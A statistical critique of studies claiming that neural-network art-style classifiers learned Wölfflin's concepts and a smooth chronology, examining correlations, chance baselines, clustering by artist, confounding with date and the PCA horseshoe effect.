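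In the 2018 results, every network had one component among its first five with almost no linear correlation with any of Wölfflin's five pairs. The same was true of the coordinate that separates Impressionism from Post-Impressionism in the LLE map of the fine-tuned AlexNet. Elgammal and colleagues conclude that the pairs cannot express the difference between those two styles. Noisy ratings could have hidden a weak correlation, and r would miss a curved relation, but the conclusion is plausible because Wölfflin was not trying to describe how Van Gogh differs from Monet.

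### Are the five pairs distinct?

Wölfflin saw his pairs as five views of one thing, but some researchers treat them as separate measurements. *M-ArtAgent* (2026), which describes a system for finding artistic influences, calls them "(approximately) orthogonal axes". It defines the two ends of each axis with text prompts and scores each painting with an encoder such as CLIP. Ghildyal and colleagues tested a similar use of prompts with CLIP before fine-tuning it, and found correlations between −0.06 and 0.06 with the participants' ratings. Five axes made this way could be orthogonal and still not measure Wölfflin's pairs.

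A direct test would be to correlate the five sets of ratings with one another and correct for attenuation. Suppose the ratings for closed/open form and multiplicity/unity correlated at 0.6, and each set had a reliability of 0.7. The corrected correlation would be 0.6/0.7, or 0.86, so the two sets would measure nearly the same thing. Other researchers can run this test because Jha and colleagues released their ratings. They should repeat it within each century, since a high correlation could still come from the choice of paintings.

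### Judging style from a painted apple

Researchers can also learn what people mean by style by having them compare paintings without giving them Wölfflin's terms. *Zooming in on style* (Zhao, Stumpel and colleagues, 2023) used 48 square details of apples from paintings made between 1487 and 2019. The cropping removed composition, clothing and most other clues to a painting's date. In each trial, participants saw three apples and chose the two most similar in style. The researchers excluded about a fifth of the 415 online participants for careless answers.

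Showing every set of three apples would have required 17,296 trials, so the researchers chose 16 apples as landmarks and showed all 560 sets of three landmarks. They then showed each of the other 32 apples with every pair of landmarks, bringing the total to 4,400 trials. Two landmarks counted as dissimilar if participants seldom paired them. Multidimensional scaling, which turns dissimilarities into distances, placed the landmarks in three dimensions, and the researchers fitted the other apples around them. As a check, they had included one Cézanne apple twice, and the two copies landed very close together.

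One of the three dimensions had a correlation of 0.69 with the painting's year. The apples also lay roughly in date order along a curve, like the loop in the 2018 plot for AlexNet. People can evidently judge style consistently from a small detail, and their judgements contain information about date even when the subject is always an apple.

In a second experiment, 224 participants rated the apples on nine properties, and the researchers measured colour separately. The first dimension mainly reflected how smooth the apple looked and how coarse the brushstrokes were, which is close to Wölfflin's linear/painterly contrast. The other two were associated with hue and colour intensity. Hue did not explain the correlation with date, which only fell to 0.66 after the researchers controlled for hue. None of Wölfflin's pairs is about colour as such, so they seem to omit something people rely on when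 they compare styles. The experiment provides little evidence about the pairs that concern composition, because the cropping removed it.

Zhao and colleagues measured agreement by correlating each person's ratings with the mean of the others. The average correlation ranged from 0.59 for colourfulness to 0.85 for the properties that people agreed on most. These figures are favourable because, of the 30 people who rated each property, the researchers dropped those who spent less than a second per trial, then kept only the 15 who agreed best with the rest. They did this because some participants seemed to have read the scale backwards. If one of five raters read the linear/painterly scale backwards, a painting that deserved a 5 would average 4.2, and one that deserved a 1 would average 1.8.

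Participants also had trouble rating smoothness and brushstroke coarseness separately. The instructions said that smoothness referred to the apple's skin and coarseness to the paint, yet the two sets of ratings were almost exact opposites. An apple painted in rough strokes is hard to see as smooth. Similarly, a rater who sees blurred outlines may score a painting as both painterly and unified, which would make the two concept pairs correlate more strongly in the ratings than in the paintings.

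## Correlating axes with Wölfflin's concepts

Elgammal and colleagues reported a match between the first two principal axes and Wölfflin's pairs. This match held in all five networks with the reduced layers, and the first two LLE coordinates matched the same pairs. The table gives the absolute value of each correlation.

| Network | First principal axis, planar/ recessional | Second principal axis, linear/ painterly | First LLE coordinate, planar/ recessional | Second LLE coordinate, linear/ painterly |
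|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, fine-tuned | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| AlexNet, from scratch | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| VGGNet, fine-tuned | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| VGGNet, from scratch | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| ResNet-152, fine-tuned | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance two quantities have in common, so at r = 0.5 they share 25%. The first principal axis shares 13% to 28% of its variance with the planar/recessional ratings, and the second shares 7% to 23% with the linear/painterly ratings. Even at r = 0.5, knowing a painting's position on an axis would reduce the typical error in guessing its rating by only 13%.

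These figures give a second reason to doubt Elgammal and colleagues' statement that two axes aligned with Wölfflin's concepts explain most of the variance in art history. In the fine-tuned AlexNet, the two axes explain 60% of the variance in the activations. The planar/recessional ratings account for 24% of the variance along the first axis, and the linear/painterly ratings for 13% along the second. Regardless of how the 60% is split between the axes, the matched concepts account for only 11% to 15% of the total variance. The same calculation gives 7% to 9% for the fine-tuned VGGNet and 19% to 21% for ResNet. Even if the ratings had a reliability of just 0.6, correcting for that would raise the ResNet figure to about 35%, still less than half.

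### What the first axis might represent

The first axis of the fine-tuned AlexNet also correlated with closed/open form (0.24) and linear/painterly (0.23). Its planar end was more linear and more open. In Wölfflin's scheme, planar and linear go with closed form, so this axis does not reproduce his contrast between the Renaissance and the Baroque.

Elgammal and colleagues also interpret the axis as a contrast between figurative art and abstract or distorted art. Abstract paintings often look flat, so an axis that separated them from figurative ones would probably correlate with planar/recessional ratings too. Recomputing the correlation on figurative paintings alone would help distinguish the two interpretations. If the correlation nearly disappeared, "figurative/abstract" would be the better name for the axis.

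AlexNet's fifth axis matches Wölfflin's contrast most closely, with Renaissance paintings towards one end and Baroque paintings towards the other. It correlated with absolute/relative clarity (0.36), multiplicity/unity (0.30), closed/open form (0.28) and linear/painterly (0.16), all in the direction he described. But it explains at most about 12% of the variance, since the third to ninth axes together explain about 35% and each explains no more than the one before it.

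The researchers also argue that the networks did not rely on subject matter. Their evidence is that Renaissance art, which is mostly religious, lies close to abstract and Pop art in the plot of the first two axes. However, two paintings can be close on these axes and far apart on a later one. In AlexNet, 40% of the variance lies outside the plot, and much of that could reflect differences in subject matter.

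The agreement among the five networks is the best evidence in the 2018 study that the pattern is real. If each network's first axis had matched one of the five pairs at random, the chance that all five would match the same pair would be 1 in 625. But the networks were trained on the same images and labels, and the researchers compared them with the same ratings of the same paintings. The pattern evidently doesn't depend on one network design, but it could still depend on the ratings or the paintings.

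### Why zero correlation does not mean no relation

Elgammal and colleagues found near-zero linear correlations between one LLE coordinate and Wölfflin's pairs, and concluded from this that the pairs can't express the difference between Impressionism and Post-Impressionism. Two invented examples show that such correlations can be near zero even when the pairs do express the difference.

Suppose 50 Impressionist paintings lie at +1 on the coordinate, 50 Post-Impressionist ones at −1, and 900 others at 0. The first two groups each average 4.5 on the five-point scale from linear to painterly, and the other paintings average 3. The correlation is zero, yet paintings at either end are much more painterly than those in the middle. The researchers' conclusion would still be right in this case, because the ratings don't distinguish the two styles.

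Now suppose the Impressionist paintings average 4.5 and the Post-Impressionist ones 3.5. This is a large difference, but if the ratings of all 1,000 paintings have a standard deviation of 1.2, the correlation is only 0.13. The 900 paintings in the middle weaken the correlation, and a slight opposite trend among them could bring it to zero. Comparing the average ratings of the two styles would avoid both problems.

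### Two later studies with new ratings

Jha et al. and Khan et al. repeated the comparison with ratings from people they had briefly trained. Jha et al. recruited raters on the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk and tested VGG16, ResNet50 and ResNet101, each with and without the reduced layers, on 1,000 paintings. For each of Wölfflin's pairs, they reported the largest absolute correlation with any of the first ten principal components. Khan et al. used 6,000 paintings and the first 30 components, and reported results for individual pairs only for ResNet50.

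| Pair | Jha and colleagues, range over six classifiers | Jha and colleagues, ResNet50 | Khan and colleagues, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear/painterly | 0.20–0.41 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Planar/recessional | 0.10–0.32 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Closed/open form | 0.13–0.35 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Multiplicity/unity | 0.15–0.36 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Absolute/relative clarity | 0.10–0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Khan and colleagues write that they "reconfirmed" the 2018 finding that style classifiers implicitly learn Wölfflin's principles. Their results do show some correlation, but not the pattern that Elgammal and colleagues described. The planar/recessional pair had the highest correlations in 2018 but the lowest in the 2024 results. It was also the lowest for four of the six classifiers in the 2021 study, and no higher than joint third for the other two.

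The contrast is sharpest for the networks most like those of 2018. With the reduced layers, Jha and colleagues found correlations of 0.10 to 0.17 for planar/recessional, compared with 0.37 to 0.53 in 2018. The later studies also had the advantage of being able to pick the best of 10 or 30 axes, while the 2018 figures for this pair all come from the first axis.

### What could explain the difference

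The studies are hard to compare because they selected their correlations differently. Elgammal and colleagues looked for the pair that best matched a given axis, while Khan and colleagues looked for the axis that best matched a given pair and didn't report which axis it was. Their 0.19 for planar/recessional could come from the first component or from the 25th, which would account for very little of the variance, so it can't confirm a claim about the first two axes.

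The studies also used different paintings. The 2018 ratings covered works by 60 well-known artists from Artchive. Jha and colleagues chose about 170 works from each century between 1400 and 2000. Khan and colleagues used paintings from WikiArt and report 1,000 from each century from 1100 to 2000, although their total of 6,000 fits only six centuries. Khan and colleagues also recorded activations after the rectifier instead of before it, which can change the principal components.

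Less reliable ratings could have lowered the later correlations, but the earlier correction for reliability showed that this effect was probably too small to explain the difference. Random errors also wouldn't explain why a different pair had the strongest correlation, unless they affected planar/recessional much more than the other pairs.

The discrepancy might be due to raters understanding the terms differently. The later surveys described absolute clarity as realistic representation. If the main axis in these networks contrasts figurative with abstract art, it should correlate strongly with ratings of realism. Art historians using Wölfflin's own definition of clarity might not have rated the paintings that way, and the flatness of abstract art could have made planar/recessional the best match in 2018. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by asking art historians to rate the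 paintings from the 2021 study.

Low correlations with single axes also don't prove that a network lacks the concept. The scores on different principal axes are uncorrelated, so their squared correlations with a concept add up. If ten axes each correlated at 0.19 with planar/recessional, together they would account for 10 × 0.19² = 36% of the variance in the ratings, and a weighted sum of their scores would correlate with the ratings at 0.60. The concept would be present in the activation space but spread over too many axes to name any one of them after it.

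### The largest of thirty correlations

When many correlations are computed, some will be large by chance, so choosing the largest can mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a well-known example of this problem from 2009, when researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using standard methods, they found places in its brain whose signals seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because they had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

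The paper includes a similar demonstration with the language model BERT, using random weights, so the model had learned nothing. For 300 sentences from film reviews, some principal components in its layers still correlated with whether the sentence was positive or negative, at the usual 5% significance level. As the paper notes, these weak correlations would probably not remain significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

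Khan and colleagues do not report how many significant correlations their method would find by chance, but the number can be estimated. They compared 30 components with Wölfflin's five pairs of concepts, which makes 150 correlations per network for each set of images. At the 5% level, about seven or eight would look significant even if none of the axes were related to the concepts.

They also applied the method to 400 images from each of several generative networks. If an axis is unrelated to a rating, its correlation over 400 images varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√400, or 0.05. A correlation of 0.12 would therefore be fairly unusual for a single axis, but the largest absolute correlation among 30 unrelated axes averages about 0.12, or 2.3 standard deviations.

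Khan and colleagues report results for nine networks on six sets of generated images, each averaged over the five pairs. The 54 averages range from 0.08 to 0.15, with a mean of 0.118. Chance alone would give 0.116, so the results for generated art are indistinguishable from no correlation.

The researchers take these low values as a sign that generated art varies less along Wölfflin's pairs than human art does. The ratings do vary less. On the linear/painterly pair, for example, their standard deviation was 0.14 for images from StyleGAN2, one of the generators, and 0.22 for human art. A narrower range can weaken a real correlation, but chance-level values are not evidence that a real correlation exists.

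However, Ghildyal and colleagues could partly predict the ratings of generated art with their fine-tuned version of CLIP. They tested it on images from StyleGAN2 and StyleCAN2, a variant trained to depart from existing styles. The ratings are therefore not just noise, and the images contain information about them that the 30 axes don't seem to capture.

The 2021 study by Jha and colleagues makes this harder to interpret, because it found an average correlation of 0.31 between ResNet50's best axes and the five pairs for the StyleGAN2 images, compared with 0.11 in the 2024 study. The images are very probably the same, since both papers describe the same selection procedure and report almost identical scores for how much people liked them. The 2024 study examined 30 components instead of ten, which cannot by itself lower the maximum correlation. The components or the ratings must therefore have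 changed, perhaps because the researchers retrained the network, used different activations or calculated the components from a different set of images. Neither paper explains the discrepancy.

The results for human art are clearly above chance. Khan and colleagues collected 262,000 annotations, which equals five ratings of all 9,200 human and generated works on each pair plus their surveys of emotions and liking, so all 6,000 human works had ratings. With that many works, the largest of 30 chance correlations would average 0.03, while the nine networks' averages for human art range from 0.17 to 0.34.

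A correlation above chance doesn't have to come from learning styles. Neither Khan and colleagues nor Elgammal and colleagues report a comparison with an untrained network.

Jha and colleagues also applied their method to the discriminator of StyleGAN2, a network trained without style labels to tell real paintings from generated ones. On real paintings, the discriminator's best axes had an average correlation of 0.40 with Wölfflin's five pairs of concepts, the same as ResNet50's. For absolute/relative clarity, the correlation was 0.69 for the discriminator and 0.67 for ResNet50. Correlations of this size evidently don't require style labels. Perhaps many networks that learn from paintings develop such axes, because the properties that people rated account for some of the most obvious differences between pictures.

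### Many paintings by few artists

The calculations so far treat every painting as separate evidence, although works by the same artist carry less information than unrelated ones. The loss depends on how similar an artist's works are in both their ratings and their positions on the axis. The usual measure is the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if all works by an artist have the same value and 0 if they are no more alike than works by different artists. With n paintings, m per artist, and intraclass correlations ρ₁ and ρ₂ for the two quantities, the effective sample size is approximately

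n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ₁ × ρ₂).

Elgammal and colleagues do not report intraclass correlations, so this example assumes that both are 0.7. If the 1,000 rated paintings were split equally among all 60 artists, each artist would have 16.7 paintings, and the effective sample size would be 1,000/(1 + 15.7 × 0.49), or about 115.

The correlation of 0.36 between AlexNet's second axis and the linear/painterly pair would then be much less certain. Its 95% confidence interval would run from 0.30 to 0.41 with 1,000 independent paintings, but from 0.19 to 0.51 with an effective sample of 115. The correlation is probably still real, but it could account for as little as 4% or as much as 26% of the variance.

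Elgammal and colleagues also chose the most strongly correlated of five pairs for each axis. With an effective sample of 115 and five unrelated pairs, the largest absolute correlation would average 0.15 and exceed 0.24 about one time in twenty. The correlations for the first axis are all at least 0.37, well above 0.24, but the lowest for the second axis, 0.26 in the fine-tuned VGGNet, is only just above it. The estimates of 0.15 and 0.24 are rough because the true intraclass correlations could be higher or lower than 0.7, and overlap between the pairs would reduce the effective number of comparisons.

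Clustering is less of a problem for the 2024 results for human art. If the 6,000 works came from 600 artists with ten works each, the same assumptions would give an effective sample of about 1,100. The largest of 30 chance correlations would then average 0.07, still far below the lowest reported average of 0.17.

### A shared link with date

An axis can correlate with planarity simply because paintings' positions on it and their planarity both changed over time. Suppose later paintings tend to be flatter and have brighter pigments. A network that responded only to the pigments would produce an axis that correlates with planarity, even if it couldn't detect depth.

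Partial correlation estimates how much of a correlation remains after removing the straight-line effect of a third quantity. If r is the correlation between the axis and the concept, a the correlation between the axis and date, and c the correlation between the concept and date, the partial correlation is

(r − a × c) / √((1 − a²) × (1 − c²)).

For the first axis of the fine-tuned AlexNet, r is 0.495 and a is 0.455. The study doesn't give c, the correlation between planarity and date. If c is 0.6, the partial correlation is (0.495 − 0.273)/√(0.793 × 0.64), or about 0.31, and the shared variance falls from 24% to 10%.

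If the other networks' signs follow the same pattern as AlexNet's, their partial correlations would be between 0.18 and 0.28. ResNet, which has the highest correlation in the original table, would drop from 0.53 to 0.23 and rank fourth of the five, because its first axis correlates more strongly with date.

Whether researchers should remove the effect of date depends on what they want to claim. Wölfflin's theory concerns how form changed over time. If a network responds to planarity itself, and planarity increased over the centuries, the axis will also correlate with date, and removing the effect of date will understate what the network learned. If the network responds to pigments or to the condition of old paintings, removing it is right. Researchers can't tell which is the case from the correlations alone.

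For the second axis, a straight-line correction for date may remove too little of its effect. According to Elgammal and colleagues, the paintings run from linear in the Renaissance to painterly in Impressionism and back to linear in abstract and Pop art. The overall correlation between date and painterliness could therefore be near zero even though date predicts painterliness well. Comparing paintings within the same half-century would deal with such curved trends, and would be closer to how an art historian explains the differences between two contemporaries.

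### Fairer tests

Researchers could account for both the choice of axis and the clustering by artist with a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the data to estimate what would occur by chance.

1. Average the axis positions and the ratings for each artist, so that 60 artists give 60 rows.
2. Calculate the correlation between every axis and every pair, and record the largest absolute value.
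3. Shuffle the ratings among the artists, keeping each artist's five averages together. Any link between axes and ratings is now accidental, but the overlap between the pairs remains.
4. Recalculate all the correlations and again record the largest.
5. Repeat the third and fourth steps 10,000 times, and count how often the shuffled maximum is at least as large as the real one.

If 200 of the 10,000 shuffles match or exceed the real maximum, the p-value is about 0.02. Because the search covers the same axes and pairs in each shuffle as in the original analysis, the p-value needs no further correction for multiple comparisons. Averaging by artist discards differences among an artist's own works, which might be interesting. Shuffling paintings individually would keep those differences, but it would break up the clusters and underestimate the size of chance correlations.

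Held-out data gives a better estimate of how large the correlation is. Researchers would use half of the artists to choose which axis goes with which pair, then measure the correlation on the other half, where the choice of axis can't inflate it. The split has to be by artist, because otherwise Monet's paintings could be in both halves and the second half would not be an independent test.

The strictest approach is to publish a prediction that names the axis and the pair before looking at the data. Psychologists adopted this practice, known as preregistration, after many of their published results proved to be false positives. From the 2018 study, one could predict that in a new style classifier with the reduced layers, the first principal axis will correlate more strongly with planar/recessional than with any other pair, and the second with linear/painterly. The later studies collected ratings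 that could test this prediction, but reported only the best match among 10 or 30 axes. Anyone who trains such a network could check the first two axes against the public ratings from 2021.

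## Why paintings line up by date

The strongest correlations in the 2018 study are with date, not with Wölfflin's pairs. In the fine-tuned ResNet, the first LLE coordinate has a correlation of 0.81 with a painting's year, although the network received no information about dates or the order of styles.

Elgammal and colleagues call the result a "smooth chronology". In their plot of AlexNet's first two principal axes, the paintings run clockwise around the centre, from the Renaissance at the bottom through Baroque and Romanticism to Impressionism at the top. Cubism follows, then abstract and Pop art, which lie close to the Renaissance.

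To measure this pattern, the researchers correlated each painting's date with its angle around the centre of the plot. Their table labels these correlations "radial", which normally refers to distance from the centre, but a figure caption gives the same value for AlexNet and labels it "angular". For example, a painting with scores of 3 and 4 on the two axes is 5 units from the centre at an angle of 53 degrees, and the correlation uses only the angle.

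### A straight direction fits about as well

The table shows absolute correlations with date for the Artchive paintings. The column for the best straight direction is a new calculation from the first two columns.

| Network | First axis | Second axis | Angle | Best straight direction | First LLE coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, fine-tuned | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| AlexNet, from scratch | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
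| VGGNet, fine-tuned | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| VGGNet, from scratch | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| ResNet-152, fine-tuned | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The squared correlations of different principal axes with date add up, as they do for Wölfflin's pairs. For the fine-tuned AlexNet, 0.455² + 0.555² = 0.515, so the best weighted sum of the two scores has a correlation of √0.515 ≈ 0.72 with date. This weighted sum corresponds to the straight direction across the plot that best tracks date.

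In four of the five networks, this direction matches date slightly better than the angle does. Elgammal and colleagues found something similar when they combined AlexNet's two axes with weights proportional to the correlations. The combination had a correlation of 0.71 with date, against 0.69 for the angle, but they emphasise the circle in their conclusions.

If paintings lay evenly around a full circle in exact date order, the angle would correlate with date at 1 and the best straight direction at only 0.78. The actual correlations show no such advantage for the angle, so they give no reason to prefer a circle to a straight trend. They don't disprove a circle either. Angles jump from 360 degrees back to 0, so neighbouring paintings at 359 and 1 degrees count as far apart. Scatter near that jump lowers the angle's correlation more than the straight direction's, and the study doesn't report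 where it placed the jump.

They also show that neither axis alone captures date. In the fine-tuned AlexNet, the direction that best orders paintings by date runs almost diagonally between the two axes when they are rescaled to equal variance. In the other networks, it lies closer to one axis or the other. A researcher who examined the axes one at a time would therefore underestimate how well the space orders paintings by date.

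The chronology is a trend too loose to date individual paintings. If the Artchive dates had a standard deviation of 150 years, the typical error would be 90 years with a correlation of 0.80 and about 120 years with a correlation of 0.59.

### The axes change with the collection

The same networks give quite different axes on the 62,000 dated WikiArt paintings than on Artchive. The correlation between ResNet's first axis and date falls from 0.66 on Artchive to 0.03 on WikiArt, and AlexNet's falls from 0.46 to 0.12. In VGGNet, the axis that follows date most closely is now the fifth.

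The published correlations for each axis again allow a calculation of the best straight-line fit, this time using different sets of axes.

| Fine-tuned network with reduced layers | First two axes | Best two axes | All axes needed for 95% of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.67 | 0.79 (second and fourth) | 0.87 (ten axes) |
| VGGNet | 0.21 | 0.75 (third and fifth) | 0.83 (nine axes) |
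| ResNet-152 | 0.72 | 0.78 (second and fifth) | 0.84 (seven axes) |

VGGNet's first two axes account for only 4% of the variance in dates, but its third and fifth account for 56%. The usual two-dimensional plot therefore leaves out most of what VGGNet learned about chronology, because that information lies in directions that carry less of the variance in this collection.

These fits are probably better than they would be on new paintings, since most of the WikiArt paintings were also training images. A better test would find the date direction using WikiArt paintings and then measure its correlation with date on Artchive, leaving out any artist who appears in both. If the correlation remained strong, the direction would be a stable feature of the network, even if the principal axes changed.

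### How much date is in a style label?

Style names carry a lot of information about date. Someone who knows only that a painting is Rococo can guess 1750 and will seldom be wrong by more than a few decades. The 2018 study lacks the natural baseline, which would predict a painting's date from its style label alone. This baseline would calculate the average date of each style in one set of paintings, then assign that average to every painting of the style in another set.

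The baseline's correlation with date is √(1 − s²/S²), where S is the standard deviation of all the dates and s is the standard deviation within a style. Approximate midpoints for the twenty styles (such as 1450 for the Early Renaissance, 1885 for Impressionism and 1970 for Pop art), weighted by the number of images in each style, have a standard deviation of about 125 years. If dates within a style typically have a standard deviation of 40 to 60 years, the style label alone would correlate with date at roughly 0.90 to 0.95.

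That is higher than the 0.87 that AlexNet reached with ten axes. The midpoints are guesses, but moderate changes to them would not overturn the result. A high correlation with date is therefore not evidence that the network learned anything about history beyond what is in the labels.

However, the baseline needs dates to put the styles in sequence, and the network was given none. The training procedure treated the twenty styles as unordered categories, so placing Baroque next to Pop art would have made no difference to the training objective. The labels can explain why paintings of the same period form groups, but they can't by themselves explain why the groups are in chronological order.

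If twenty styles were placed in the plot at random, two axes would still be expected to account for 2/19, or about 11%, of the variance in the styles' average dates. On Artchive, the best straight directions account for 34% to 64% of the variance in the paintings' dates.

If the twenty styles were equally large and their positions were random draws from a bell curve, chance would produce a result at least as high as the fine-tuned VGGNet's 34% about 3% of the time, and one at least as high as ResNet's 64% about once in 6,000. But Artchive may not represent all twenty styles well. With only twelve styles, those chances would be about 15% and 1%. The fine-tuned VGGNet's result would then be unremarkable by itself, but ResNet's would still be hard to attribute to chance.

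The fits that use all the axes are less impressive than they look, because adding axes makes it easier to recover any ordering of the styles, including an alphabetical one. With ten axes and twenty styles, random values would account for 53% of the variance in the average dates, compared with AlexNet's 76% on WikiArt.

The most informative test would compare paintings within a single style, where they all have the same label. Realism is a good candidate because its merged label covers more than a century. If the network places later Realist works further along the date direction, that order must come from the images. Otherwise, the chronology may only be twenty style groups in roughly the right order.

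### Do neighbouring styles look alike?

Elgammal and colleagues believe that paintings line up by date mainly because of visual similarity. They argue that the network is trained only to group paintings of the same style, so the smooth transitions between styles must come from resemblances among the paintings.

Paintings may line up by date because borderline works draw styles together. A network tends to place a painting with features of both Impressionism and Post-Impressionism between the two styles, and it tends to do the same with Romanticism and Realism. Few paintings look half Rococo and half Minimalist, so little draws those groups together. If styles that are close in time share more borderline works, the whole set will tend to line up by date.

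Networks don't need training on photographs to line paintings up by date. Those that started from random weights reached 0.65 and 0.66 with their best straight directions, within the range of the fine-tuned networks. The experiment with painted apples showed that people also find date-related similarities without Wölfflin's concepts.

But "visual similarity" covers more than style in an art historian's sense. Varnish, pigments and cracks can indicate a painting's age. Sitters wear the clothes of their time, and a painting of a railway bridge can't be from the Renaissance. A network could use these clues to put paintings in date order without responding to how the artists handled form. Researchers could check some of this by removing colour or blurring fine detail such as cracks, then measuring the date correlation again. These changes would also remove some stylistic information, so a drop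 would be hard to interpret, but an unchanged correlation would rule out the removed feature as the explanation.

The result also does not establish that "style changes smoothly over time". Even if styles had changed abruptly, a plot of 1,485 dots coloured by year could look smooth because the network had placed a few ambiguous or mislabelled paintings in the gaps between styles. Testing for smoothness would require comparing the rate of change within styles with the rate at the borders between them.

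### The arch effect

A third explanation concerns the reduction method. When data follow a simple sequence, principal component analysis often draws the sequence as a curve. Statisticians call this the arch or horseshoe effect.

An arch can arise when a measure of dissimilarity works well for similar items but levels off for very different ones. For example, suppose an Impressionist painting is at a distance of 1 from both a Renaissance painting and an abstract one. If all three lay on a straight line with the Impressionist painting in the middle, the other two would be 2 apart. If the measure puts them only 1.5 apart, the three points must form a triangle, with an angle of about 97 degrees at the Impressionist painting. With many paintings, the line bends into an arch.

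A style classifier is likely to have this property. Training rewards it for telling the Renaissance apart from Impressionism, but once two styles are well separated, moving them further apart gains very little. Neural collapse is the extreme case, in which every pair of styles is equally far apart.

Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, worked out the mathematics of this effect after seeing it in voting data. They measured how often 401 members of the US House of Representatives disagreed in 669 votes from 2005, and used multidimensional scaling to turn the disagreements into a map. The map showed two horseshoes, one for each party, with members roughly in order of ideology along each.

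Their model places points at equal intervals along a line, so the true structure has one dimension. If every distance were accurate, scaling would recover the line exactly. Instead, they replaced each distance d with 1 − exp(−d), which is close to d for neighbours but levels off for distant points. For a point at position x between 0 and 1, the first two components are then approximately

sin(3.67(x − ½)) and cos(6.39(x − ½)),

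apart from a constant subtracted from the second. The first rises along most of the line, while the second rises and then falls. Plotting one against the other gives a horseshoe although the points have only one real property, their place in line.

In a simplified version, t runs from 0 to π along the sequence, and the components are x = cos t and y = cos 2t. Since cos 2t = 2cos²t − 1, the points lie on the parabola y = 2x² − 1. Diaconis and colleagues point out that their curve isn't exactly a parabola, because its first component turns back slightly near both ends and the tips curl inwards.

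Five evenly spaced paintings on the parabola would be at (1, 1), (0.71, 0), (0, −1), (−0.71, 0) and (−1, 1). Their angles around the centre are 45, 0, −90, −180 and −225 degrees, which span three-quarters of a full turn and correlate with the paintings' order at 0.99. An open arch can therefore produce the strong link between angle and date that Elgammal and colleagues present as evidence of a circle.

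The arch also suggests another reading of the second axis. Painterliness along this axis rises until Impressionism and then falls, as the second component does for any data that form a simple sequence. Any property that peaks in the middle of the sequence will correlate with it. Painterliness may be such a property, but so may outdoor scenes or visible brushwork, and the correlation with Wölfflin's pair can't show which of them the network responds to.

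### Horseshoes elsewhere

The greenish warbler, a songbird, gives genetics an example of a sequence that lies on a geographic ring. Its populations surround the Tibetan plateau, and neighbouring populations interbreed all the way around except in Siberia, where the two ends of the chain meet but do not mate. Novembre and Stephens (2008), in *Interpreting principal components analyses of spatial population genetic variation*, applied PCA to genetic markers from these birds. The plot was a horseshoe rather than a ring. The first component followed a bird's position along the chain, and the second followed its distance from the middle.

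Their theory explains the difference. If similarity depends only on distance and the populations lie along a line, the components are approximately cosine waves of increasing frequency. If the populations lie around a closed ring, the waves come in pairs with the same frequency, such as cos t and sin t. The first pair traces a circle. The birds' range forms a ring on the map, but the populations at the two ends of the chain are not genetically close, so the line case applies.

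Similar shapes appear even in data with no meaningful order. *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) shows that smooth signals that don't oscillate and differ only by shifts in time can produce wave-like components. Dyer and Kording (2023) stress in their commentary, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, that very different datasets can share the same components, so an attractive plot is compatible with many explanations.

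*the purposeful drunkard*, a post on the forum LessWrong, demonstrates this with random walks, in which each point is the previous one plus random noise. In two or five dimensions, the first two components look erratic. In 500 dimensions, they form a clean arc, although the steps are still random. The post also describes plots of neural network layers in which researchers had interpreted one component as a steady development and another as a behaviour that peaks halfway. The same picture was later found in random walks.

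Such a walk also resembles the 2018 results in that a few components hold most of the variance. A comment on the post gives the first component's share as at least 6/π², or 61%. In a long walk through many dimensions, later shares fall with the square of their rank, so the second component holds about 15%. The first two hold 76%, and twelve reach 95%. In the 2018 networks, the first two held 60% to 74%, and six to ten were needed to reach 95%. The comparison is loose because paintings of one period also differ among themselves. But if each style had departed from the last in a random direction, the resulting history could still look as if a few factors had driven it.

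According to another comment, dismissing every arch is also a mistake, because the data may still have a real order and the turning point of the second component may mark a real midpoint in a process. For paintings, the arch effect presupposes some sequence, so it explains the shape of the plot but not why the paintings are ordered by date.

### Line, ring or sheet?

A plain arch does not fully match the 2018 correlations. In an arch from evenly spaced data, date should have a correlation of about 0.99 with the first component and zero with the second. In the fine-tuned AlexNet, the correlations are 0.46 and 0.55. Even with a lot of scatter, date should correlate more strongly with the first component, but in two of the five networks it correlates more strongly with the second.

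Uneven dates might tilt the arch. Artchive is missing the eighteenth century, which divides its paintings into an early and a late group. Diaconis and colleagues found that with two completely separate groups, the first component divides the groups and the next two order the points within them. Artchive's groups are less separate, since Baroque and Romantic paintings can still resemble each other, but the gap could change how date is split between the axes.

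If the paintings formed a closed ring, the first two components would have equal variance, so the date direction could fall anywhere between them. Readers could use the study's plot of cumulative variance to check whether the two variances are equal.

A simpler possibility is that the paintings differ in two largely separate ways. When Novembre and Stephens simulated populations on a square grid, the first two components were usually perpendicular gradients across the square, and the angle of the first varied from run to run. If paintings vary in, say, abstraction and painterliness, and both changed over the centuries, date would run diagonally across the two axes even if the paintings did not form a circle. This explanation fits the published correlations at least as well as a ring does, and it resembles the researchers' interpretation, in which Wölfflin's two pairs span the plane.

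Distances in the full activation space would help decide whether the styles form a ring or a line whose distances level off. On a ring, the Renaissance should be closer to Pop art than to Impressionism, which lies on the far side of the circle. On the line, the two ends should be at least as far apart as any other pair of styles. These distances can be calculated from the average activations of each style, without PCA.

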